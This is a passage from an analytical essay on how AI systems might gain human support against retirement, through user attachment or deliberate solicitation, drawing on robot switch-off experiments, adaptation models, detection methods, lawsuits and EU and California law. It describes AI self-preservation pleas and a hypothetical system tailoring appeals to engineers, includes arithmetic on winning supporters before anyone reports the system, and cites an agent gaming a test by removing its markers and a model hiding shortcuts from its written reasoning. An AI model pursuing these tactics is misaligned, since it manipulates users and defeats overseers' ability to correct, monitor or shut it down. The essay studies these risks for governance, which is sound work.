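The movement's decline after GPT-4o's retirement is more damaging to the parasite account. If the personas were patterns of text that any large model could sustain, they should have survived the loss of one model. Users carried personas to Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, but apparently not in large enough numbers to keep the movement growing. The essay accepts that lineages may often die out when companies replace models. But a simpler explanation is that GPT-4o was unusually prone to producing these personas, and most of the phenomenon ended when it was retired. The personas would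 then be a product of how one company trained one model, and people would have more control over them than the comparison with parasites suggests.

### Using attachment that already exists

An AI system with a goal of its own would win supporters more easily if many users were already attached to AI models. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it should begin with people who already sympathise. If a company had spent years selecting endearing models, many of its users would already dread losing one.

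Even a short acquaintance can make people considerate towards a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues examined the replies of people who kept talking after the "I exist solely for you" message. These people had known the chatbot for a quarter of an hour, yet 54 per cent of the replies were polite, and some participants reassured it while repeating that they had to go. Someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year may well do more, though we can't estimate how much more from this experiment.

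A system could also improve on what selection produced. *Persona Parasitology* points out that a language model can try different approaches and see what works, whereas biological parasites don't plan. Suppose selection has produced a persona that says it fears being deleted. A strategic system could use that appeal with sympathetic users, offer its benchmark results to an engineer, and avoid the subject with anyone who finds it creepy. It wouldn't have to invent the appeal or create the affection that makes it work.

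An AI system's requests could then affect which behaviours appear in later models. The Spiralist manifestos show how this might work, since their authors hoped that future models would learn from them. If a company trained its next model on thousands of such texts, that model might make similar requests even if it had no goal. The Spiral Personas are the closest real case of a system turning attachment into active support, but they are better evidence that this behaviour can arise than that a system planned it.

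### Whether the remedies still differ

Critics of this combined view can object that the distinction matters because the two pathways need different remedies. If a chatbot asks for support because users rewarded it for asking, the company should change what it rewards. If the chatbot pursues its own survival in many situations, changing one reward won't be enough, and the company should limit which people and systems the chatbot can reach. A company that treats every case as a mixture may waste months on the wrong problem.

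Those who defend the combined view can reply that fixing only the visible behaviour may make things worse, and Williams and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer people away from booking instead. Users were still rewarding it for avoiding bad news, and the filter had blocked only the crudest way of doing so. They also mixed in standard safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training data in some runs. The therapy chatbot stayed about as harmful, but its scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity improved.

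By the same reasoning, a company that trained its chatbot never to say "don't delete me" might find that the chatbot discourages deletion in some other way. The company would have to correct the feedback used in training as well as the plea itself. This is a good reply, but it still depends on the distinction between the two pathways. Williams and colleagues could explain why their filter failed only because they knew that ratings were driving the behaviour. If the chatbot had been pursuing a goal that no longer depended on ratings, better ratings might not have helped either.

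A company needs to know what sustains the behaviour now, which may differ from what started it. A habit that began with thumbs-up ratings could become a stable goal that further training might fail to remove. None of the cases here shows that this has happened. The chatbot in the experiment did what its simulated users rewarded, and the Spiral Personas declined when one model disappeared.

*Persona Parasitology* suggests filtering Spiralist text out of training data and changing how models use memory and take on user-defined personas. Both measures would slow a pattern that spreads without a plan, and would also deprive a strategic system of ways to preserve itself. The drawback is that people value chatbots that remember them and have some character, and the essay's author would be sorry to see companies remove all personality from their models. The author also thinks that training a model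 to deny more firmly that it has a persona would probably achieve little and could backfire.

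## Which pathway moves people more, and how fast

Solicitation relies on a request, while selection relies on a manner that people grow fond of. Researchers can compare the two by varying both in one experiment, as Horstmann, Bock and colleagues did with a robot that people could turn off (*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, 2018).

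### A plea and a friendly manner

The experiment had 85 participants, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Some met a friendly Nao that joked, talked about its birthday and said it looked forward to seeing them again. Others met a businesslike one that recorded each answer and moved on. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the robot.

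At the end, a voice over a loudspeaker told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, Nao then objected: "No! Please do not switch me off!" It added that it was scared of staying in the dark. Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. A friendly conversation beforehand made no significant difference to the choice (P = 0.24), nor did it make the plea significantly more effective.

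A difference of 28 percentage points is large for such a short appeal, but with so few participants the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 42 points. The result for friendliness is much less certain. If a friendly manner really doubled the share of people who left the robot on, from 11 to 22 per cent, an experiment of this size would detect that less than a third of the time.

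People liked the friendly robot more than the businesslike one, and those who liked the robot more felt more stressed after deciding whether to switch it off. But liking it didn't make them slower to do so. When the robot stayed silent, people took about five seconds whichever version they had met. When it objected, those who had met the businesslike version took 14 seconds on average, and those who had met the friendly one took only 6. Horstmann and colleagues suspect that the objection was more confusing from a robot that had shown no feelings before.

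An earlier experiment by Bartneck and colleagues (2007) varied how the robot behaved beforehand, but not whether it objected to being switched off. According to *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), the participants played Mastermind with the robot and then had to switch it off, believing that this would erase its memories and personality. They hesitated almost three times as long if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, but all of them switched it off.

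### When someone has told you to switch it off

Leaving Nao on broke no rule, and three of the 14 people who did so said it was because they had a free choice. An engineer with orders to retire a model would be disobeying them by leaving it on. Őrsi and colleagues came closer to that situation by telling 106 students in advance to switch Nao off after finishing a task with it. As each student went to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

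At that point 35 of the students, or 33 per cent, didn't switch it off. That is close to the 30 per cent in the earlier experiment, even though these students were disobeying a clear instruction. Őrsi and colleagues had no group with a silent robot, so we can't tell how many students would have hesitated anyway.

The 35 include students who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter assured them that switching Nao off was safe and wouldn't harm it, and according to the paper, everyone then switched it off. So the plea briefly stopped a third of the students, but reassurance from the experimenter was enough to overcome it. A company could similarly give staff someone to consult before they act on a system's request.

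The students' relationship with the robot again made little difference. About the same share left Nao on whether they had worked with it as an equal, supervised it or only talked to it. Among students who rejected the plea, those who had supervised Nao did so faster. But students who already had positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to leave it on, which gives some support to the view that selection makes people more receptive to solicitation. Years of using endearing chatbots could make people more sympathetic to AI systems in general, even though ten friendly minutes may do little.

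People can also feel a loss when a machine makes no appeal to them. In an experiment reported in *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm appeared to watch, and then switched the arm off. Most described the arm as if it had died when all its motors cut out at once, but most said it had gone to sleep when it slowly folded itself up first. So a developer has some influence over how people experience a shutdown, which a company could also use when retiring a popular chatbot.

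### From robots to chatbots

In an experiment, a robot that begs not to be switched off is in the same room as the person, who can switch it off by pressing a button. Chatbots have no body, and a company usually decides whether to retire one. But people may talk to a chatbot every day for a year, which gives attachment far more time to develop than ten minutes in a laboratory.

In the closest newer experiment, also by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,160 US adults talked to an AI companion for five or 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion answered either neutrally or with the hook about having one more thing to say. The hook kept people talking much longer, and it worked equally well after the short and the long conversation.

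This fits the robot experiments, but it isn't strong evidence against attachment. The hook makes people curious, which doesn't require them to be fond of the chatbot, and 15 minutes is little time to form a relationship. De Freitas and colleagues think appeals to guilt might work better after longer or more intimate conversations. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a relationship-seeking manner didn't significantly change how many people chose to say goodbye to their model, though it made people sadder to lose it.

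When people are about to make a decision, asking them for support seems to influence them more than being likeable. The petition experiments support this, since a seven-minute conversation got many more people to sign. But all of these experiments compare a request made at the moment of decision with a friendly manner that had only minutes to take effect. Nobody seems to have given people a warm or a neutral chatbot for several months, then had it either ask for help or stay silent when its maker announced that it would be retired. Until someone does, we don't know whether a year of attachment would influence people more than a persuasive plea.

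### Three speeds of adaptation

How fast each pathway works depends on how quickly AI systems get better at winning supporters. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) offers the most useful model of this, comparing three ways a population can adjust after its environment changes.

Individuals in the model choose between two actions. In each generation only one action succeeds, the same one for everybody, and only those who chose it leave offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction *p* of its members choose that action. A lineage whose members all chose the action more likely to succeed would die out the first time that action failed.

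*Growth regret* measures how much growth a lineage loses by behaving differently. If a fraction *f* of its members choose the first action, its growth regret is

*R* = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

This is the difference in expected logarithmic growth per generation between that lineage and the best possible one. It is zero only when *f* equals *p*. For small errors, it increases with the square of the error, so a lineage twice as far from the best behaviour loses about four times as much.

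In Lo and Zhao's baseline, *p* changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the best behaviour for the new environment, and the rest still have the old behaviour. The growth regret of the old behaviour, which Lo and Zhao call Δ, is about 0.081, so the old lineage grows roughly 8 per cent less per generation than the new one.

With *selection alone*, no lineage changes its behaviour, so the rare new lineage has to outgrow the old one. With *inherited learning*, the old lineage closes a fixed fraction λ of the gap in each generation (10 per cent in the baseline) and passes the improvement on. With *agent-directed search*, the AI system also creates variants of itself, each closing a random part of the gap, up to half. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before.

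Lo and Zhao simulated this 200,000 times. The table gives the average number of generations each mechanism needed to reduce growth regret to a given share of its starting level.

| Mechanism | To 10% | To 1% | To 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Inherited learning | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Directed search, 1 variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Directed search, 10 variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

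Selection takes 125 generations to reach 10 per cent and only 20 more to reach 1 per cent. Nearly all of the delay occurs because the new lineage starts so rare that its growth barely affects the average. Lo and Zhao call this delay the *seed penalty*. By their formula, making the new lineage ten times rarer at the start would add about 28 generations. Learning and search avoid the penalty because they can improve the old lineage instead of replacing it with a rare one.

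This ranking holds in the long run if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In the baseline, the right-hand side is about 7.8 per cent, so learning that closes 10 per cent of the gap per generation only just meets the condition. If learning were too slow to meet it, selection alone would eventually reduce regret faster, though it would still have to overcome the seed penalty. Adding search to learning always speeds up adaptation, but with diminishing returns: adaptation with ten variants is less than twice as fast as with one.

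AI companies use all three mechanisms, selection, inherited learning and search, on users' attachment, so attachment-based selection may not be slower than solicitation, in which the AI system searches for what works. Users provide selection when they choose between finished chatbots. Training on thumbs up and thumbs down resembles inherited learning when the next model keeps what the last one learned. A/B testing is also a search, but the company's staff direct it instead of the AI system.

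Solicitation does have a much shorter cycle. If a generation is one six-month round of training and release, even the 6.2 generations that search requires would take about three years. A system trying to persuade somebody can attempt several different appeals in an afternoon.

### Getting to the wrong place faster

Speed helps only if the evaluator favours the right behaviour. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that favours the wrong one. The system then approaches the wrong target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and creating more variants gets it there sooner. It keeps improving by the evaluator's measure, but its real growth regret never falls to zero.

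Natural selection can still correct the population, because a lineage with the right behaviour grows faster, but the correction is slow when the error is small. If the baseline evaluator aimed at 0.55 instead of 0.60, then by Lo and Zhao's formulas, search with one variant would approach the wrong target about 80 times as fast as selection would correct the mistake.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code, one agent was tested for hallucinated tool use, which means claiming to have used a tool without doing so. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on to detect the problem.

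OpenAI tracks return visits, which can reflect attachment as well as usefulness. A company that tests more versions against this measure, and tests them faster, will therefore produce attachment sooner, even if it only wanted to be useful. Better experiments won't prevent this unless the company also measures something that distinguishes attachment from usefulness.

### What the model leaves out

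Lo and Zhao's model does not include resistance, such as users complaining about a clingy chatbot, engineers reporting a suspicious request or regulators intervening. The environment in the model changes once and then stays the same, whereas people who discover that a system is trying to influence them may become harder to influence.

This matters more for solicitation than for attachment. Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves in the right direction and that a bad one wastes only the effort of producing it. For a system that is secretly looking for allies, one bad attempt may prevent any more. The system also can't count on an evaluator to tell it whether an attempt worked. An executive who stops replying to its messages may be busy, unconvinced or reporting it to the security team.

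So the model is a reasonable guide to how quickly a company could make its chatbots more endearing, as long as users don't object. It is much less useful for estimating how quickly a system could build a group of human allies. The two calculations below are rough attempts to fill these gaps. They use invented numbers to illustrate how each pathway works, not to forecast.

### How long user choice takes without a central decision

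Suppose a company offers two versions of a chatbot. The warmer one keeps 92 per cent of its users each month and the other keeps 90 per cent. New users replace those who leave, and they choose between the versions in proportion to how many users each has kept. The ratio of the warmer version's users to the other's then grows by about 2.2 per cent every month (0.92/0.90 ≈ 1.022).

If the warmer version starts with 1 per cent of users, the ratio has to grow from 1:99 to 1:1. That takes

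log(99) / log(0.92/0.90) ≈ 209 months

or more than 17 years. Starting from one user in 10,000, as in Lo and Zhao's baseline, it would take about 35 years. No chatbot is likely to stay on the market for that long, so if this were the whole process, we could probably ignore it.

The result depends on what people do when they leave. If everyone who left one version moved to the other, the warmer version would reach half of all users in about a year. That growth would be weak evidence about the effect of warmth, because most of it would happen even if both versions were equally good at keeping users. People would move back and forth until the numbers evened out.

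A company doesn't have to wait for any of this. It can randomly assign users to the two versions and compare how many are still there after a month. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it needs

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

users for each version. A service with hundreds of millions of users could find 6,400 without difficulty. If the company likes the result, it can make the warmer version the default for everybody at the next release.

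Few companies would ignore the warmer version's advantage in keeping users. After a year it would still have 37 per cent of its original users, compared with 28 per cent for the other version. Even if the gap in monthly retention were half as large, at 91 against 90 per cent, a company could detect it with only about 13,500 users per version. User choice alone would then take more than 34 years to raise the warmer version's share of users from 1 per cent to half.

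According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose the HH version of GPT-4o in much the same way. The company didn't need to wait for people to abandon other versions one by one.

Selection is therefore slow only while no central decision-maker acts on it. A developer that tracks which version keeps more users can do in a couple of months what would take the market decades. But people can also reverse a decision made this fast, as OpenAI showed when it began withdrawing HH three days after completing the release. A developer may not want to reverse a change that keeps more of its customers, however.

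The process may be slower but harder to stop when no central actor runs it, as with personas that users copy from one another as text. The cycles for these personas could be much shorter than a month. If each cycle took a week and the advantage per cycle stayed the same, a rare persona would catch up with its rival in about four years, instead of 17 with monthly cycles.

### How many supporters a system can win before somebody reports it

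For solicitation the important comparison is between winning people over and getting caught. Suppose a system approaches people one at a time. A share *c* of them become supporters, a share *d* report the approach, and the rest do neither. On average, the system wins

*c*/*d*

supporters before the first report. If *c* is 0.1 per cent and *d* is 0.01 per cent, it wins ten, after approaching about 10,000 people.

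How many supporters the system wins before the first report depends a lot on luck. With these numbers, it wins none about one time in 11, and seven or fewer about half the time.

A more persuasive appeal doesn't help the system if it also alarms people, because only the ratio of *c* to *d* matters. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how likely they were to complain publicly about an app or warn others. On a 100-point scale, the average was 35 after a neutral goodbye, 36 after the hook about one more thing, and 62 after "I exist solely for you". A system that learned to avoid needy language could therefore win more supporters before the first report without becoming more persuasive.

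An earlier experiment by De Freitas and colleagues gives a small hint about how often people speak up. About 970 people received one of the manipulative goodbyes, and one of them posted a screenshot on Reddit, where other participants described the chatbot as clingy or possessive. One post in 970 would be a reporting rate of about 0.1 per cent, ten times the rate in the example, and would leave the system with an average of only one supporter. But this is a single case, on a forum where people discuss the studies they take part in. People might report a request for secret help more often than an awkward goodbye, or less often if they sympathised with it.

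The first report doesn't stop the system immediately, either. Suppose the system approaches 10,000 people a day and its developer takes three days to act, about as long as OpenAI took with HH. The system would win another 30 supporters in that time. At a million approaches a day it would win another 3,000, although the developer might respond sooner because such a large campaign would be hard to miss.

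How useful those supporters are depends on who they are. Thousands of ordinary users signed the petition for GPT-4o and didn't prevent its retirement, but ten people with access to a model's weights might be more than enough to do so.

But a system can't assume that it will do as well with engineers. If it approached 20 of them with the same *c* of 0.1 per cent, it would have only a 2 per cent chance of winning even one. To succeed with so few people, it would have to be much more persuasive with each, and the trust it has built up at work could help. Suppose that 5 per cent of engineers would agree and 0.5 per cent would report the approach. Agreement is still ten times as likely as a report, but the system has a 64 per cent chance of winning at least one of the 20 and about a 10 per cent chance of being reported by at least one of them.

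No experiment has measured these rates for people who would risk their jobs by helping. If the rates are anywhere near this high, solicitation works best when a few well-placed people are enough, because the system can stop before somebody reports it. A mass campaign has to continue long after the first report is likely.

The company can also make a report more likely. If it trained its engineers to treat any such request as a security incident, and 5 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent reported it, the chance of at least one report among the 20 would rise from about 10 to 64 per cent. On average, the system would then win over only one engineer before the first report. It could approach fewer people to lower the risk of being reported, but it would then be less likely to find anyone willing to help.

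## Which pathway is easier to detect, attribute and forbid

People often claim that deliberate persuasion is easier to govern than user attachment because it leaves evidence that helps them detect it, trace it to its source and ban it. An engineer who reports a suspicious request from a chatbot can usually show investigators the request itself, because chatbots persuade in writing and their developers can keep copies. Someone who has slowly grown fond of a chatbot has no comparable evidence. The claim is stronger for detection than for attribution or prohibition.

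### What persuasion leaves behind

Transcripts are the most useful evidence. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws examples from interviews and chat logs, including the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults. Some chatbots asked users to do chores to earn money for the chatbot, or to change schools so that the two could be closer together. One interviewee described a companion that would suddenly say "Don't abandon me" in the middle of a cheerful chat. The requests are obvious to anyone who reads these messages.

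A single line like this may be role-play. A series is better evidence, because a system that comes back with a new argument after each refusal shows that it has a goal and is adapting to the person. But a developer can see the series only by linking conversations that may be weeks apart, and El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people don't review most of what chatbots and users write to each other. Many models also write out their reasoning before they reply, so a plan to win somebody over may appear there first.

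Developers use software to search all this text. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest detecting manipulation with a *classifier*, a model that labels text. Developers could build one by instructing a language model to do the task or by training it further. Before a release, testers also try to provoke manipulation (red teaming) and run trials to see whether the model changes what people believe or do. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks, but that September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities in its own framework.

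A classifier that counts manipulative techniques can miss persuasion that works. In the experiment by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Gemini was about as persuasive without instructions to manipulate as with them, but a classifier would have flagged the version told to manipulate far more often.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a plea for support, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of the pleas but also flags 0.1 per cent of all other conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the classifier would flag 900 real pleas and about 100,000 conversations without one, so only one flag in 112 would be correct. The flags would still be good enough to find out whether the model makes such pleas, because someone who read 500 flagged conversations at random would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one.

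If a system made three appeals to one engineer and none to anybody else, the same reader would have only about a 1 per cent chance of coming across one of them. To catch such a system, a developer would have to monitor conversations with its own staff separately, and more closely than those with customers.

### When punishing intent hides it

Written reasoning is good evidence only if training hasn't taught the model to leave things out of it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts applied by accident to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

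The shortcuts did not involve persuasion, but a company could easily make the same mistake with solicitation. If it found a model planning to win over an engineer and trained the model not to write such plans, the model might still approach engineers, and the company would have lost its best evidence of why. A company that leaves the reasoning alone can at least check whether the plans disappear when it changes something else, such as the rewards that may have produced them.

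The claim that solicitation is easy to catch has two weaknesses. The evidence is plentiful at first, but a developer that acts on it carelessly may select for models that leave less of it. Also, a classifier is built to detect what its designers have thought of, so it may miss a system that argues honestly for its own preservation.

### Why no single conversation looks wrong

Attachment is hard to see for a different reason, which is that it may build up over many conversations. Hiniker and colleagues found that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often praise a request, answer it, and then offer something more, such as extra ways to cook potatoes. A reviewer who read any one of these replies would see a helpful assistant. Over hundreds of conversations, the same habit may be part of why someone returns every evening, but no single reply is responsible.

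Even asking users directly reveals little one person at a time. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with relationship-seeking models scored about 6 points higher on separation distress. Suppose that individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 25 points on the 100-point scale. If we picked one person from a warm group and one from a cold group, the person from the warm group would report more distress only about 57 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. But a randomised trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with

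*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 6² ≈ 272

people in each group. Random assignment matters here because lonely people may seek out warmer chatbots, in which case a simple comparison of users would confuse the effect of the chatbot with the loneliness that led them to it.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.03 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That was at least 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced by about 80 per cent the replies that fell short of its standards for such conversations, and promised to include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models.

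These figures should be read with caution because OpenAI wrote the definition, did the counting and decided what to publish. The definition also concerns attachment at the expense of someone's wellbeing, obligations or relationships with other people, so a contented user who would campaign against a model's retirement might never write a message that counts. The 80 per cent improvement is in what ChatGPT says to people who already show signs of reliance, so it doesn't measure how many people became attached.

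Outsiders can detect a plea from one screenshot, but they need a trial or access to the company's records to detect attachment. The difference is smaller for the company, which could add a question to its A/B tests asking a few hundred users how they would feel about losing the model. The hardest case to detect is probably a capable system that solicits a handful of insiders, because neither a screenshot nor a survey of users would reveal it.

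### Tracing an effect to its cause

Attribution means tracing an effect on people to the system, decision or company that caused it. For solicitation, identifying the model is easy, because a transcript records which model made the request and when. Finding out why a model asked for protection is much harder, because the words could be identical whether it has a goal of surviving, a user led it to ask, somebody wrote a character who begs, or users rewarded begging in the past.

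A developer can try to tell these apart by running the conversation again with one thing changed. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did this with the shutdown test, and the resistance disappeared when they rewrote the instructions. This method works in a laboratory but less well for a chatbot with a year of somebody's conversations in its memory, especially if the developer has since changed the model. So the system's own goal, which distinguishes solicitation from attachment, is also the hardest part to prove.

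Attachment is hard to attribute because it has many causes, not because a single cause is uncertain. OpenAI, which had full access to the model and the training data, concluded that several changes had combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025. An individual user's attachment also depends on events in their life, such as bereavements, moves and breakups, and on the other apps they use.

A simple calculation shows what this does to an individual claim. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 users of a neutral chatbot become severely dependent on it, compared with 1.3 in 1,000 users of a warmer one. Among 100 million users, the warmer manner has made 30,000 extra people dependent. But 130,000 of its users are dependent altogether, and the chance that warmth made the difference for any particular one of them is

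0.3 / 1.3 ≈ 23 per cent

Courts in civil cases usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. In cases about drugs and chemicals, some American courts have therefore asked for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk. By that standard all 130,000 users would lose their cases, including the 30,000 whom the warmer manner affected.

### What the lawsuits allege

People have sued anyway, and they can sue a company without identifying the reward signal responsible. The law firm ZwillGen describes several suits alleging that chatbots fostered dependency, facilitated suicide or otherwise put engagement before safety. One of the best known concerns Adam Raine, a California teenager whose family says ChatGPT played a role in his suicide. By October 2026 OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of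 Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

Tech Policy Press also reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

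The states' approach avoids much of the arithmetic above. If a company told the public that a product was safe when it knew otherwise, the state can usually challenge the statement without proving exactly what the product did to each user. A family that sues over a death must prove what the product did to the person who died, but it may have a long transcript and much stronger evidence about that person than any population study could supply.

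These are allegations, and no court appears to have held OpenAI liable for making people attached to ChatGPT. The nearest decision came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death to proceed against Character Technologies, which makes Character.ai. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling decided only that the case could go ahead, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard it.

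If other courts follow the same reasoning, a plaintiff could blame a design that encourages dependence without identifying a particular sentence that caused the harm. This would especially help plaintiffs in attachment cases. But all these suits concern harm to users or the public. A plaintiff who complained only that attachment had made a model hard to withdraw would struggle to show an injury of their own.

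When an AI system solicits support, the company's obvious defence is that nobody there told it to. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) reports that a state law, AB 316, stops developers and users of AI from defending civil actions by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it. A California court therefore has less need to decide whether a system was pursuing its own survival.

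Deliberate persuasion is not clearly easier to attribute overall than user attachment. Investigators can trace either one to a company, which is usually enough for a lawsuit. To find out what to fix, they have to prove that the system had a goal in the case of persuasion, or separate many small causes in the case of attachment. Persuasion is easier to attribute in the narrower sense that a transcript shows which system said what to whom.

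### What three laws cover

As of December 2026, the laws most relevant to the two pathways are the EU's AI Act, California's law on companion chatbots and China's rules on human-like AI services. All three impose duties on companies or people, not on AI systems, so they cover an AI acting on its own behalf only if they make someone answerable for what it does.

| Law | An AI acting for itself | A company's design | Attachment nobody intended |
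|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Yes, if it manipulates or deceives and significant harm is likely | Yes, on the same conditions | Only if manipulative or deceptive techniques caused it and significant harm is likely |
| California SB 243 | Only for certain content, mainly about self-harm | Disclosure and safety procedures | No |
| China's Interim Measures | Yes, within companion services | Yes, including a ban on dependence as a goal | Partly, through a duty to warn the user |

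### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that employs subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to somebody. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

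The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change, shows that this wording did not change. The amendment added two bans to Article 5, both concerning sexual imagery. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives their starting date as 2 December 2026.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, state that the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, despite the word "purposefully" in the ban. A system might, for instance, learn to game human feedback, which is almost exactly what Williams and colleagues' chatbot did. The guidelines also say that the system itself may pursue the objective of distorting behaviour. So the EU's ban covers an AI acting for itself, and the provider or the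 organisation using it pays the fine.

Another of the Commission's examples comes close to the worry about human control. A system recognises when it is being evaluated, stops its unwanted behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The Commission calls this particularly dangerous because it defies human oversight, but the ban covers even this system only if significant harm is reasonably likely.

This condition creates the main gap in coverage of solicitation. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, sometimes with wider harm to society. A user who signs a petition after a manipulative plea has lost almost nothing. If the petition helped to keep a dangerous model running, the later harm to other people might count, but a regulator would have to show a plausible link between the plea and that harm. The list does not include being unable to switch a system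 off as a harm in its own right.

The ban also doesn't cover lawful persuasion, so a system that argued its case openly and accurately could continue. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that many real attempts to persuade mix good reasons with manipulation, which makes them hard to classify. In their example, a fitness coach cites sound medical evidence and also shames the client's body. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, which is when an AI company's own engineers are likely to be working with a new model.

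The word "effect" matters for attachment because it means a regulator doesn't have to show that the company wanted to cause harm. The regulator also doesn't have to wait for the harm to happen. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent, which can lead to harms such as suicidal behaviour. It recognises that psychological harm can build up over time and may not be apparent at first.

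But the regulator still has to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique, and it isn't clear that a warm manner is one. Under the guidelines, "merely incidental" manipulative behaviour falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely harm. A company would also dispute that the harm was significant. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people missed the warmer models more, with no measurable harm to their health. Such attachment could make a model harder to withdraw and still be legal.

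Article 5(1)(b) separately protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission notes that children are especially likely to form attachments to AI. A lonely adult with a good job would not usually qualify. Since a breach of Article 5 carries the Act's highest fines, the Commission says authorities should interpret the article's bans narrowly. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, which could interpret the bans even more narrowly.

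### California's law on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243 (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that the law requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have procedures to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to direct users at risk to crisis services. Users the operator knows are minors get further protection, including break reminders and measures against sexually explicit material.

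None of these duties concerns attachment as such. If a chatbot discloses that it is an AI and refers people to crisis lines when required, the law does not limit how dependent it can make its adult users. Nor is there a general rule against asking users for money or protection. People can sue under the law only if an operator injured them by breaking one of its requirements. They can then seek at least $1,000 per violation, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025).

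*SB 243*, an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier version that went considerably further. That version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from encouraging increased engagement or from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep people playing. This duty would have applied directly to attachment, whether or not the company meant to cause it. The trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill, and the legislature removed the duty before passing the bill.

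By July 2026 the state senate had voted 39–0 for another bill, SB 1119. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) lists the bill's subject as children's safety. A new California law would normally take effect in January 2027 at the earliest, so SB 243 is still the law to judge by. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that laws in Oregon and Washington, also due to take effect in January 2027, restrict reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors.

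### China's rules on human-like AI

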